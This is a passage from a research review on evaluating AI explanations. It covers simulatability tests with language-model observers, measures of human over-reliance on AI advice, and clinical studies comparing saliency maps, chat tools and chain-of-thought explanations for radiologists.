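Explanations made both observers much more willing to guess but only slightly more accurate when they did. Both ended at about the same level, and the stronger observer gained less because it started higher. Being more willing to guess has some value if the guesses are right, as most of these were, but it isn't the same as understanding the model better.

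Hong and Roth then gave part of the test to 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, who had to guess every time. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a normalised gain of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each condition, chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of this increase may come from seeing the questions a second time, since everyone made the predictions without explanations first.

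The volunteers' notes help to explain the gap. Volunteers did well when the explanation included a rule that they could apply to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The study is small, with 28 people and one explained model, but it gives reason not to assume that people benefit as much as language models do.

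### Language models as observers

Researchers use language models as observers because people are slow and expensive, and testing 7,000 pairs with 18 models would be impractical with volunteers. The evidence that language models are good substitutes for people is mixed. In the ALMANACS tests, GPT-4 and people led to the same overall conclusion. In the test with 28 volunteers, the observer model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

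A language model used as the observer may also ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this by having observers of up to 15 billion parameters predict the outputs of classifiers, such as one that identified a person's profession from a biography. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, observers given only the task and the possible labels scored above 70%, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

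Adding attributions, rationales or lists of related concepts produced only small gains. In one comparison, one description linked "dentist" to words such as "scholarship" and "professor" and another linked it to "dentistry" and "teeth", but both led to the same average score, 71.2%. Explanations helped most on a task with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where the observers' own knowledge was less useful.

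One possible remedy is to tell the observer to predict the other model's behaviour and not to answer the question itself. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which also measures normalised gain, does this, but scores generally fell when Poché and colleagues added a similar instruction.

Another remedy is to replace the labels with names such as "Class 1", so that the observer can't rely on what it knows about dentists. Poché and colleagues show that this rewards explanations for revealing the hidden labels. They created a fake explanation that stated which profession each class stood for and nothing about how the classifier worked, and it beat every real concept method.

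These problems affect the studies differently. When Mayne and colleagues' observers relied on their own medical knowledge, they did so with and without explanations, which may have hidden some of the explanations' value. In the reading exercise, the explanations gave the observer information it otherwise lacked, so the gains are probably too high. Poché and colleagues recommend using several observers, including more cases where the explained model is wrong, and always testing a fake explanation that leaks the labels. They didn't test large reasoning models, which may more closely follow instructions to imitate another model.

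### How the changed inputs affect the result

The same explanations can appear useful or useless depending on the questions used to test them. Access to GPT-4's chains of thought raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at predicting GPT-4's answers from 82.2% to 83.2% on questions with added background facts (a normalised gain of 6%). On questions that replaced a word such as "all" with "some", accuracy rose from 32.9% to 56.3% (a normalised gain of 35%). The volunteers had most trouble with questions that reversed an assumption, such as whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins if someone reshaped them to the right size. They were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than random guessing.

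Mayne and colleagues warn against changing too little of the input, because altering one feature at a time can't test whether an explanation captures combinations, such as age mattering more when the patient has angina. Changing too much can leave the observer needing information that no honest explanation of the original answer would mention. For example, a model might answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

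Their solution, using real cases that differ in one or two features, keeps the inputs realistic, but a model's reasons are fairly easy to guess when the topic is heart disease or income. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked instead for surprising behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of computer code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The inputs' names, "max" and "min", had misled the model, which made the mistake only once in 30 attempts when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

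Explanations did less well on cases like this. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to explain such behaviour and asked observers whether particular edits to the prompt would change it. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Three tools that read the model's activations also failed to improve Claude Opus 4.8's predictions over reading the conversation alone. These cases are harder than those a clinic would usually see, but they are also where a user most needs an explanation.

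### Whether predictive value amounts to faithfulness

Some researchers treat simulatability and faithfulness as equivalent. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), for example, measures faithfulness by how accurately an observer predicts the model. Mayne and colleagues start from the weaker principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs, but they also describe a perfect score as perfect faithfulness.

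An explanation can be false and still help an observer predict the model. Suppose angina and a nitrate spray almost always appear together in real patients' records, and a chatbot bases its answer on the angina but says that it relied on the spray. An observer who believes the explanation will still predict the chatbot's answers for real patients very accurately. A record with angina and no spray would expose the mistake, but such records are rare, so a test that draws its changed inputs from real cases will seldom include one. Artificial records can expose it, but they may describe patients who couldn't exist.

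True explanations can also fail to help an observer. "Being over 60 added 30 points" is correct for the toy patient, but an observer who applied it to someone without angina would be wrong, because age adds only 10 points for that person. Mills and colleagues make the more careful claim that an explanation must aid prediction if it is both faithful and complete. A gain of zero could therefore mean that the explanation is false, that it leaves too much out, or that the observer didn't know how to use it.

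Many users may care mainly about prediction. A clinic that wants to know which patients a chatbot will flag can use an explanation that mentions the spray, as long as its patients stay similar. If doctors began to prescribe the spray for another condition, staff would wrongly expect the chatbot to flag those patients. A judge who needs the actual grounds for a prediction can't accept the spray as a substitute for the angina, however well it predicts which patients the chatbot flags.

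## Reliance: whether dialogue helps people decide better than charts do

Someone who can predict a model's answer still has to decide whether to accept it. A doctor may know that the toy model flags every patient with angina, yet still follow it when the patient's record lists angina by mistake. To test whether explanations help with that decision, researchers have to give people some wrong advice and record whether they follow it. Many comparisons of dialogue with charts have tested something easier, such as whether people like dialogue or whether it helps them answer questions about the model.

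### Two measures of reliance

In a typical experiment, participants judge a case alone, see the model's advice, and then give a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this set-up:

rate of switching to right advice = (cases where the person switched) / (cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right)

rate of keeping right answers = (cases where the person kept their answer) / (cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong)

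People rely on a model appropriately when they have a high rate of both keeping their right answers when the model is wrong and switching from wrong answers when the model is right. A low rate of keeping right answers is over-reliance. Cases where the person and the model agreed from the start don't count, because the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice.

Suppose a doctor judges 100 patients before seeing the model's advice. Only the model is right in 20 cases, and only the doctor is right in 10.

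| What the doctor does | Switches to right advice | Keeps right answers | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Always follows the model | 100% | 0% | 20 − 10 = +10 |
| Weighs each case, with mixed success | 75% | 40% | 15 − 6 = +9 |
| Relies on it perfectly | 100% | 100% | +20 |

Always following the model works slightly better here than weighing each case, because the model is more accurate than the doctor. More accurate decisions therefore don't prove better judgement. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) notes that participants in earlier experiments, where explanations seemed to improve decisions, may just have been following a model that was better than they were.

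Vasconcelos and colleagues use a simpler measure of over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people accept. It doesn't require people to answer before they see the advice, but it also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone, so it is mainly useful for comparing groups.

### Why ratings can't replace these measures

People who trust a model more tend to follow its advice whether it is right or wrong. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked people to decide on loan applications with a model's advice. Those who trusted the model more were slightly more likely to switch to its answer when it was correct (a correlation of 0.15) and slightly less likely to keep their own correct answer when the model was wrong (−0.20). These effects roughly cancelled out, so trust had almost no relation to how often people made the correct final decision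 after initially disagreeing with the model (0.03).

People may also prefer the tools that help them least. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that made people slow down before using a model's advice, for example by making them wait for the explanation. This reduced over-reliance, but people also followed correct advice less often. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose an explanation tool by asking doctors which they preferred could easily pick one that helps them less.

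### Finding answers about a model

Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel, which translates a typed question into a query and runs it on the model, with 45 healthcare workers, including doctors, pharmacists and dentists. Participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, using TalkToModel for five and a popular dashboard for the other five. Of the participants, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, and 82% found it easier.

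They were also much more accurate with TalkToModel, answering 86% of the questions and getting 92% of those right, compared with 75% and 66% for the dashboard. Overall, they answered about 79% of all questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Thirteen people with graduate-level training in machine learning made no mistakes on the questions they answered with TalkToModel, but only 54% of them said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard, so their preferences understated how much it had helped.

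Participants in the TalkToModel study answered look-up questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. They didn't have to decide whether a patient had diabetes or whether to believe the model, so the study doesn't measure reliance. Almost half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer these with the dashboard, users had to open the right tab, select the explanation for that patient and rank the features, while TalkToModel did these steps for them.

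Barbu and colleagues found a similar problem when five people with healthcare backgrounds examined a heart disease model with a chat tool, the Explainability Assistant, and with a dashboard that used the same explanation methods. When asked which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chat. With the dashboard, all five instead named the most important feature for patients in general, which the dashboard showed in an adjacent panel.

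The chat caused a different mistake. One participant thought the language model behind it was the model that predicted heart disease. Participants rated the chat higher for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, typically by two points out of five, but they didn't typically trust it more. All three interviewed participants wanted a single tool with both chat and charts. Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people and excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other cheating. A study this small can reveal design problems, but it can't show how common they are.

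### Learning how a model behaves

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, tested whether dialogue teaches people to predict a model's output. Participants guessed whether the model would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year. They then studied its predictions for similar people, along with explanations, and retook the test. One group clicked on preset questions and read the answers in a chat window. The other group got all the answers at once in a written report.

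The two groups performed about equally well at the start, but the chat group did better in the final test (p = 0.004). The chat group was no more confident than the other group and didn't feel it understood the model any better. Both groups had access to the same prewritten answers and no language model was involved, so fluent language can't explain the chat group's advantage. Choosing a question, or reading one answer at a time, may have made people think harder.

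The participants who improved most asked more often than the others what would happen if one feature changed. Yet participants rated the answers to this question the least useful, which is another reason not to design explanations around ratings.

The main weakness is that the analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited. Among other grounds, the researchers excluded people who justified an answer in the final test with a feature that had deliberately been made irrelevant. This removes people who weren't paying attention, but also people who hadn't learned from the explanations. If more people failed to learn from one format than from the other, the comparison would be biased.

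Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, found no benefit from a chat assistant that used a language model. Forty-two participants estimated bike rentals with help from an Explainable Boosting Machine, which the researchers had trained on too little data. Some of its curves were visibly wrong, such as one showing higher demand in strong winds. All participants could see the curves. One group could also question the chat assistant, and the other could open written answers to common questions. After 16 practice cases with feedback, participants made new predictions without the assistant or the written answers.

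| | Chat assistant | Written guidance | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (the model alone) |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Regions of model error identified | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

None of the differences between the groups is statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues expect a much larger sample to give a similar result because the differences are so small. That seems too confident, since an experiment with 42 people could easily miss a moderate benefit. Participants also made only modest use of the help, and the curves may have been clear enough without it. Chat could be more useful for a model that nobody can read, and the researchers plan to test this.

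Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did. Their accuracy may have come from the curves, the feedback, or common sense about when people ride bikes. The study had no group without assistance, which would have helped separate these explanations. The written guidance also let people choose which questions to read. If choosing questions was what helped Mindlin and colleagues' participants, it makes sense that a chat assistant added little here.

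### Loan decisions with a chatbot

He and colleagues measured reliance directly, with 306 participants in five groups. Each participant decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, saw a model's advice, and could then change the decision. The model was wrong about three of the ten. One group saw only the advice. The others could also use five explanation tools:

- SHAP values for the prediction
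- the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction
- the path through a decision tree that led to the prediction
- the prediction for an altered application
- a plot of how one feature affects predictions in general

One group used these tools through a dashboard, and a second used them through a chat with buttons and prewritten replies. A third group used a chat that also directed them to the features they had named as important when they first decided. The fourth group typed questions to an agent based on GPT-4, which ran the tools and wrote its own replies.

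| Help with the advice | Switched to right advice | Kept right answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Chat with buttons | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Chat that raised the user's own reasons | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Language model agent | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

When people had first answered correctly and the model's advice was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time if they saw only the advice, 29% with the dashboard, and 11% with the language model agent. All four groups with explanations did significantly worse on this measure than the advice-only group, and the agent's users did significantly worse than the dashboard's. The gain in switching from a wrong answer to right advice was significant only for the chat with buttons. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Every group would have done better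 on average by copying the model, which was right 70% of the time.

The paper's own test found no support for the abstract's claim that the chat interface gave people a better understanding of the model than the dashboard did. Self-rated understanding didn't differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted chats, and neither did trust. The researchers also compared the three features each participant considered most important with the model's SHAP ranking, and the agent's users did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations.

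The evidence that explanations made people more compliant is strong, but the evidence that the language model made this worse is weaker. He and colleagues added the language model agent as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. Its users also chose different explanations, so the groups differed in more than the fluency of the replies. Users of the agent looked at the plots of general effects an average of 3.6 times, compared with 13.5 times for users of the chat with buttons, and made more use of SHAP values and altered applications.

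The rates of keeping right answers are also fragile, because each is an average of individual rates based on at most three relevant cases per person. There may also be a scoring problem. In the group whose chat raised their own reasons, people were right in 55% of the cases where they had first disagreed with the model. That figure would normally lie between the group's two rates, 52% and 26%, but it is higher than both. One likely explanation is that people with no relevant cases were counted as zero, which would make the rates in the table too low. This could also exaggerate the differences between groups, since people who often agreed with the model from the start had fewer relevant cases.

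Measuring how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it is simpler and avoids most of this problem. People switched 31% of the time when they saw only the advice, and 57% or 58% of the time with any of the four kinds of explanation. The dashboard and the language model agent both had a rate of 57%, so the agent was no more persuasive than the dashboard on this measure.

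### The illusion of understanding

He and colleagues suspect that the cause is an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who receive an explanation overestimate how well they understand the model and so see no need to question its advice. A language model could strengthen the illusion because its explanations sound plausible and are easy to read.

Some of the evidence fits this account. The agent's users had the poorest grasp of which features mattered, but they rated its explanations about as clear and useful as other groups rated theirs. In Hong and Roth's test with volunteers, chatbot explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In the loan study, people who found the explanations more useful were less likely to stick with a right answer when given wrong advice (correlation −0.30).

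However, He and colleagues didn't measure the illusion, which would require comparing how well people think they understand the model with how well they actually do. Their other correlations count against the illusion as an explanation. People who felt they understood the important features tended to keep fewer right answers (correlation −0.29), but so did people whose chosen features matched the model's SHAP ranking (−0.30). If false understanding were the problem, people who did understand the model should not have shown the same pattern. This evidence isn't decisive, because someone who defers to the model may also adopt its reasons and so match the SHAP ranking.

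Part of the effect may also have come from users mistaking the agent's answers for a second opinion. Some users asked the agent whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy. If it repeated the model's prediction in its own words, they may have given the advice more weight.

### How easily people can check the advice

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is often a choice, because people skip checking advice when the effort seems greater than the benefit. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. Many earlier explanations took about as much effort to check as doing the task alone, which would explain why they didn't help.

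The researchers tested this with mazes. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits was correct, and was wrong 20% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, some also saw the path to it drawn on the maze, and others got the path as a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path carefully could catch the mistake.

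The drawn path reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes but made no clear difference in easier ones, where people could check an exit without much help. Written directions contained the same information as the drawn path, but in the medium and hard mazes, people who read them accepted more wrong advice than people who saw the drawing, and did no better than people given no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. In a separate experiment, people accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

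These results are good evidence that the effort of checking matters, but they don't show that prose is worse than pictures. A list of directions has little in common with a fluent paragraph. A path through a maze is also an unusual explanation, because it proves whether the answer is right. A SHAP table may correctly show that a model rejected a loan applicant because of a low income, but not whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that explanations such as SHAP values don't necessarily show whether a prediction is true.

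*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested fluent explanations in a task where people could check the advice. The 208 participants saw eight claims, each with a language model's verdict of true or false, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and could open two source documents on the same page. One group also read a written justification of each verdict, and another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. The third group saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

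| | Justification | Explanation of uncertainty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that fluent explanations increased over-reliance. Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the bare verdict, although neither measurably improved their choices. Sun's thesis on varied explanations, which includes this experiment, treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness for a person's goal as separate qualities.

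People with explanations opened fewer documents. This may have been a sensible way to save time, since the explanations summarised the evidence. Some participants also reported that reading an explanation helped them spot errors in the model's logic. Opening fewer documents would be more worrying if the explanations misreported their sources, because fewer readers would notice.

Where the evidence appears may also matter. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources, whereas 64% of participants in this experiment opened both documents for every claim. But the tasks were different, and every group in this experiment had the documents, so the results can't show that the documents prevented over-reliance. The option to do more research also let people reject a verdict without working out the right answer.

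How easily people could check an explanation accounts for more of these results than the illusion of understanding does. It explains why the drawn paths succeeded and the written directions failed. It also fits the finding that fluent justifications did no measurable harm when people could easily read the sources. In the loan study, by contrast, the explanations described the model but gave people no independent evidence about whether an applicant would repay.

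But ease of checking can't be the only factor. Participants in the loan study switched to the model's answer almost twice as often with explanations as without them. If explanations that people can't check were merely useless, the two rates should have been about the same. The explanations seem to have made the advice more convincing, and one plausible cause is an illusion of understanding. An experiment could separate the two accounts by independently varying how fluent an explanation is and how easily people can check it. The maze experiments varied ease of checking but didn't use fluent prose, and the loan study varied the interface but gave participants no way to check whether applicants would repay.

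Both accounts support showing people the evidence along with the explanation. If the toy patient has a pulled muscle rather than angina, people can catch the mistake much more easily when a chatbot shows the original clinical note beside its reply than when it only names angina. A dashboard could show the note just as well.

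## Clinical tests on medical images

Doctors can check a saliency map against the X-ray itself, so a map that highlights the diseased part of a lung should help them catch a model's mistakes. Whether it does depends on which areas the map highlights and how doctors interpret it.

### Whether saliency maps find the disease

In 2022, a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta compared seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, with human radiologists. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* gives a plain summary of the study. It used 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients and covered ten findings, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. Two radiologists outlined every finding, and three others then outlined the same findings independently, which showed how closely experts agree.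 The team scored the maps and the second group's outlines by how well they overlapped with the first pair's:

overlap = (area inside both outlines) / (area inside either outline)

A map that covers a whole tumour plus three times as much healthy lung scores 0.25.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap was on average 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and 76% lower for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. It beat the radiologists on two findings, collapsed lung tissue and lung tissue filled with fluid. In an easier test, the team checked only whether the brightest point of the map fell inside the finding, and Grad-CAM's success rate was 29% lower than the radiologists'. The team suspects that resolution is part of the problem, because Grad-CAM produces a 14-by-14 grid, which software stretches over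 an image about 2,000 pixels wide.

A map with a low score may still be faithful to the network, because the score measures agreement with radiologists, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The network ranked an X-ray with a support device, such as a pacemaker, above one without in 97% of comparisons, yet Grad-CAM's brightest point landed on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM may have misrepresented what the network used. Or the network may have relied on something else that tends to appear in the same images, in which case the map was right. Saporta's team acknowledges that its test can't distinguish these possibilities.

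In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed saliency maps from a model for diagnosing a muscle disease and complained of "very broad and generic" highlights. Five of them fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

### Heat maps of a biased model

A heat map that correctly shows a model's bad reason for a prediction could be more valuable than one that matches a radiologist's outline, provided that doctors act on it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues trained biased models to test whether doctors would do so. One model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age.

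The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in US hospitals. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each participant was to see two cases without a model, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a biased one. Half of the participants also saw heat maps. Without a model, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added or removed.

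| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' results by about eleven points. The heat maps recovered only about two of those points, and that gain could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But clinicians who saw the maps still did much worse than they would have with no model.

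Jabbour attributes this to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Someone who sees a highlighted bone has to work out that the model is responding to age. A scoring table would list "aged 80 or over" with the points beside it.

Later studies also found little benefit from saliency maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. In one of the most rigorous, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with a model's predictions, and then with saliency maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps, but the second increase wasn't statistically significant. In another study, 45 emergency physicians used a model with Grad-CAM maps during real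 clinical work. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses.

The review's overall counts look more favourable than this, with 23 of 34 studies listed as showing a positive effect on clinicians' decisions. But one of the 23 is the neurosurgery study, where nearly all of the improvement came from the predictions, so the count partly measures the benefit of having a model. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that they did, and both used formats designed for that purpose, such as explanations that set out contrasting arguments. In one of the other four, the researchers deliberately selected wrong predictions, and clinicians accepted 86% of them.

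*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that isn't limited to images, also found mixed results. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that they worsened it.

### Text compared with saliency maps

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested written explanations against saliency maps directly. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students, mostly from the UK and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each of them read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions:

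- the AI's advice alone
- the advice with a saliency map
- the advice with a written explanation
- the advice with both

The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. In every condition the advice was right for 70% of the images. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, but the same image network made all the predictions. The best-performing fifth of participants earned double pay.

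The written explanations came from a specialised model with a 2022 design, not a current general-purpose language model. After the network classified an X-ray, a text generator received the prediction and the network's representation of the image, and wrote an explanation in the style of the radiology reports it had learned from. The generator therefore always justified a prediction the network had already made, and it had learned to imitate radiologists, not to report what drove the network's prediction. The saliency maps were Grad-CAM maps of the same network.

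Across all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI's advice was wrong, however, participants who saw only text explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw saliency maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Text alone seems to have made participants more likely to agree with the AI in general. They agreed 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

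Extra agreement with the AI does not lower average accuracy if the AI is right often enough. If its advice is right 70% of the time, a 6.2-point drop in accuracy on cases with wrong advice lowers overall accuracy by about 1.9 points, and a 2.7-point gain on cases with right advice would offset that. Agreeing more would do more harm with a less accurate AI and might be worth encouraging with a very accurate one, although it would still lead to more errors for the patients whom the AI gets wrong.

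Participants liked the text best, with an average rank of 1.85 out of 4, ahead of the combination (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and saliency maps (3.11). They also estimated that the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

### Four combinations of advice and explanation

Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues are careful to separate this from faithfulness, which they didn't measure. An explanation can score well even when the advice is wrong. Suppose the AI mistakes a patch of collapsed lung for pneumonia. Text that correctly describes the patch's position and extent is mostly accurate, and it makes the wrong diagnosis more believable. The researchers divided the explanations at the middle of the ratings and named the four combinations:

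| | Explanation rated low | Explanation rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Revealing: the flaws expose the mistake | Misleading: correct details support a mistake |
| Advice right | Confusing: the flaws cast doubt on good advice | Convincing: correct details support good advice |

Revealing and convincing explanations are useful because their quality matches the quality of the advice. In those cases, participants who saw both text and a saliency map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw advice alone, 4.5 points more accurate than those who saw only a map, and 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only text. In the misleading cases, participants who saw only text were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw no explanation.

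Text also arguably did better than it should have in the confusing cases, where people with poor text were 6.6 points more accurate than people with poor saliency maps, apparently because the flaws in the text didn't put them off. A badly placed bright patch is probably easier to notice than a wrong clause in a fluent sentence. Consistent with this, when participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated less correct saliency maps as more useful. Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted punctuation marks would help users in the same way.

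Kayser and colleagues conclude that the combination is the most useful format, but across all cases it had no significant advantage, and a doctor can't know in advance which cases it will help with. However, they chose the images so that explanations of every quality were well represented. Explanations are usually better when the prediction is right, so helpful combinations may be more common in a real clinic than in the experiment.

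The researchers made many comparisons, and some differences were no longer significant after they corrected for this. The benefit of the combination in the revealing and convincing cases remained significant. It is unclear how the results would carry over to a current language model. Better descriptions of the image would help when the diagnosis is right, but they could make a wrong diagnosis even harder to reject.

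### Similar cases, prototypes and cancer stages

An AI can also explain its advice by showing similar images from earlier cases. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared this with explanations that point to parts of the X-ray. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* reports that 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The type of explanation affected their accuracy and trust, even when they weren't aware of it.

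Inherently interpretable models can mislead too. *Proto-Caps* describes a model that classifies lung nodules by scoring attributes that radiologists use and showing a typical example of each. In a test with six radiologists, the explanations raised accuracy when the model was right but made a wrong diagnosis more likely when it was wrong. The radiologists said the explanations matched their diagnostic criteria, which may be why the explanations persuaded them in both cases. Six people are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

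Different explanation formats may also expose different mistakes. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists examined three kinds of explanation for a system that determines how far a cancer has spread. One kind let them verify individual lesions but not how the system derived a stage from them. They most trusted another kind, which resembled their own clinical reasoning but took more effort to read.

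### Chain-of-thought explanations for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used a general-purpose language model, a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

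One group worked without the model. A second saw a short answer with little or no explanation. A third saw a differential diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a brief justification for each. The fourth saw a chain of thought of about 190 words that led to one diagnosis.

| Advice | Radiologists | Model's own accuracy | Gain over no advice, in points | 95% interval |
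|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% for the first entry, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only the chain-of-thought group did significantly better than the group without advice. It also beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the differential-diagnosis group by 9.7 (p = 0.004). The advantage over the short-answer group was no longer significant at the 5% level after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and skills. Radiologists rated the three kinds of advice as about equally helpful.

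The main difficulty is that the groups received different diagnoses as well as different explanations. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers. It was correct in 16 of the 20 cases with a chain of thought and in 15 with a short answer, and the first entry of its differential diagnosis was correct in 13. Each case counts for five percentage points, so the one extra correct answer could account for up to five of the 7.2 points between the chain-of-thought and short-answer groups.

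Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this confound in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, chain of thought still performed best. They then kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. In this analysis, chain of thought had no significant benefit. The chain-of-thought group scored 94.0%, and the differential-diagnosis group scored 95.8%.

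The researchers reply that the restriction removes the cases where advice made the most difference. That is a fair point, and scores this high also leave little room for one format to beat another. The format may therefore still help despite the restricted analysis, but the headline result doesn't show how much. A cleaner experiment would give some radiologists the diagnoses from the chain-of-thought version without the reasoning.

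### Whether the reasoning helped radiologists catch mistakes

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to radiologists being better able to judge when to override the model if they can read its reasoning. They also report how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, which can be used to test this explanation.

| Model's diagnosis and explanation | Short answer | Differential diagnosis | Chain of thought |
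|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

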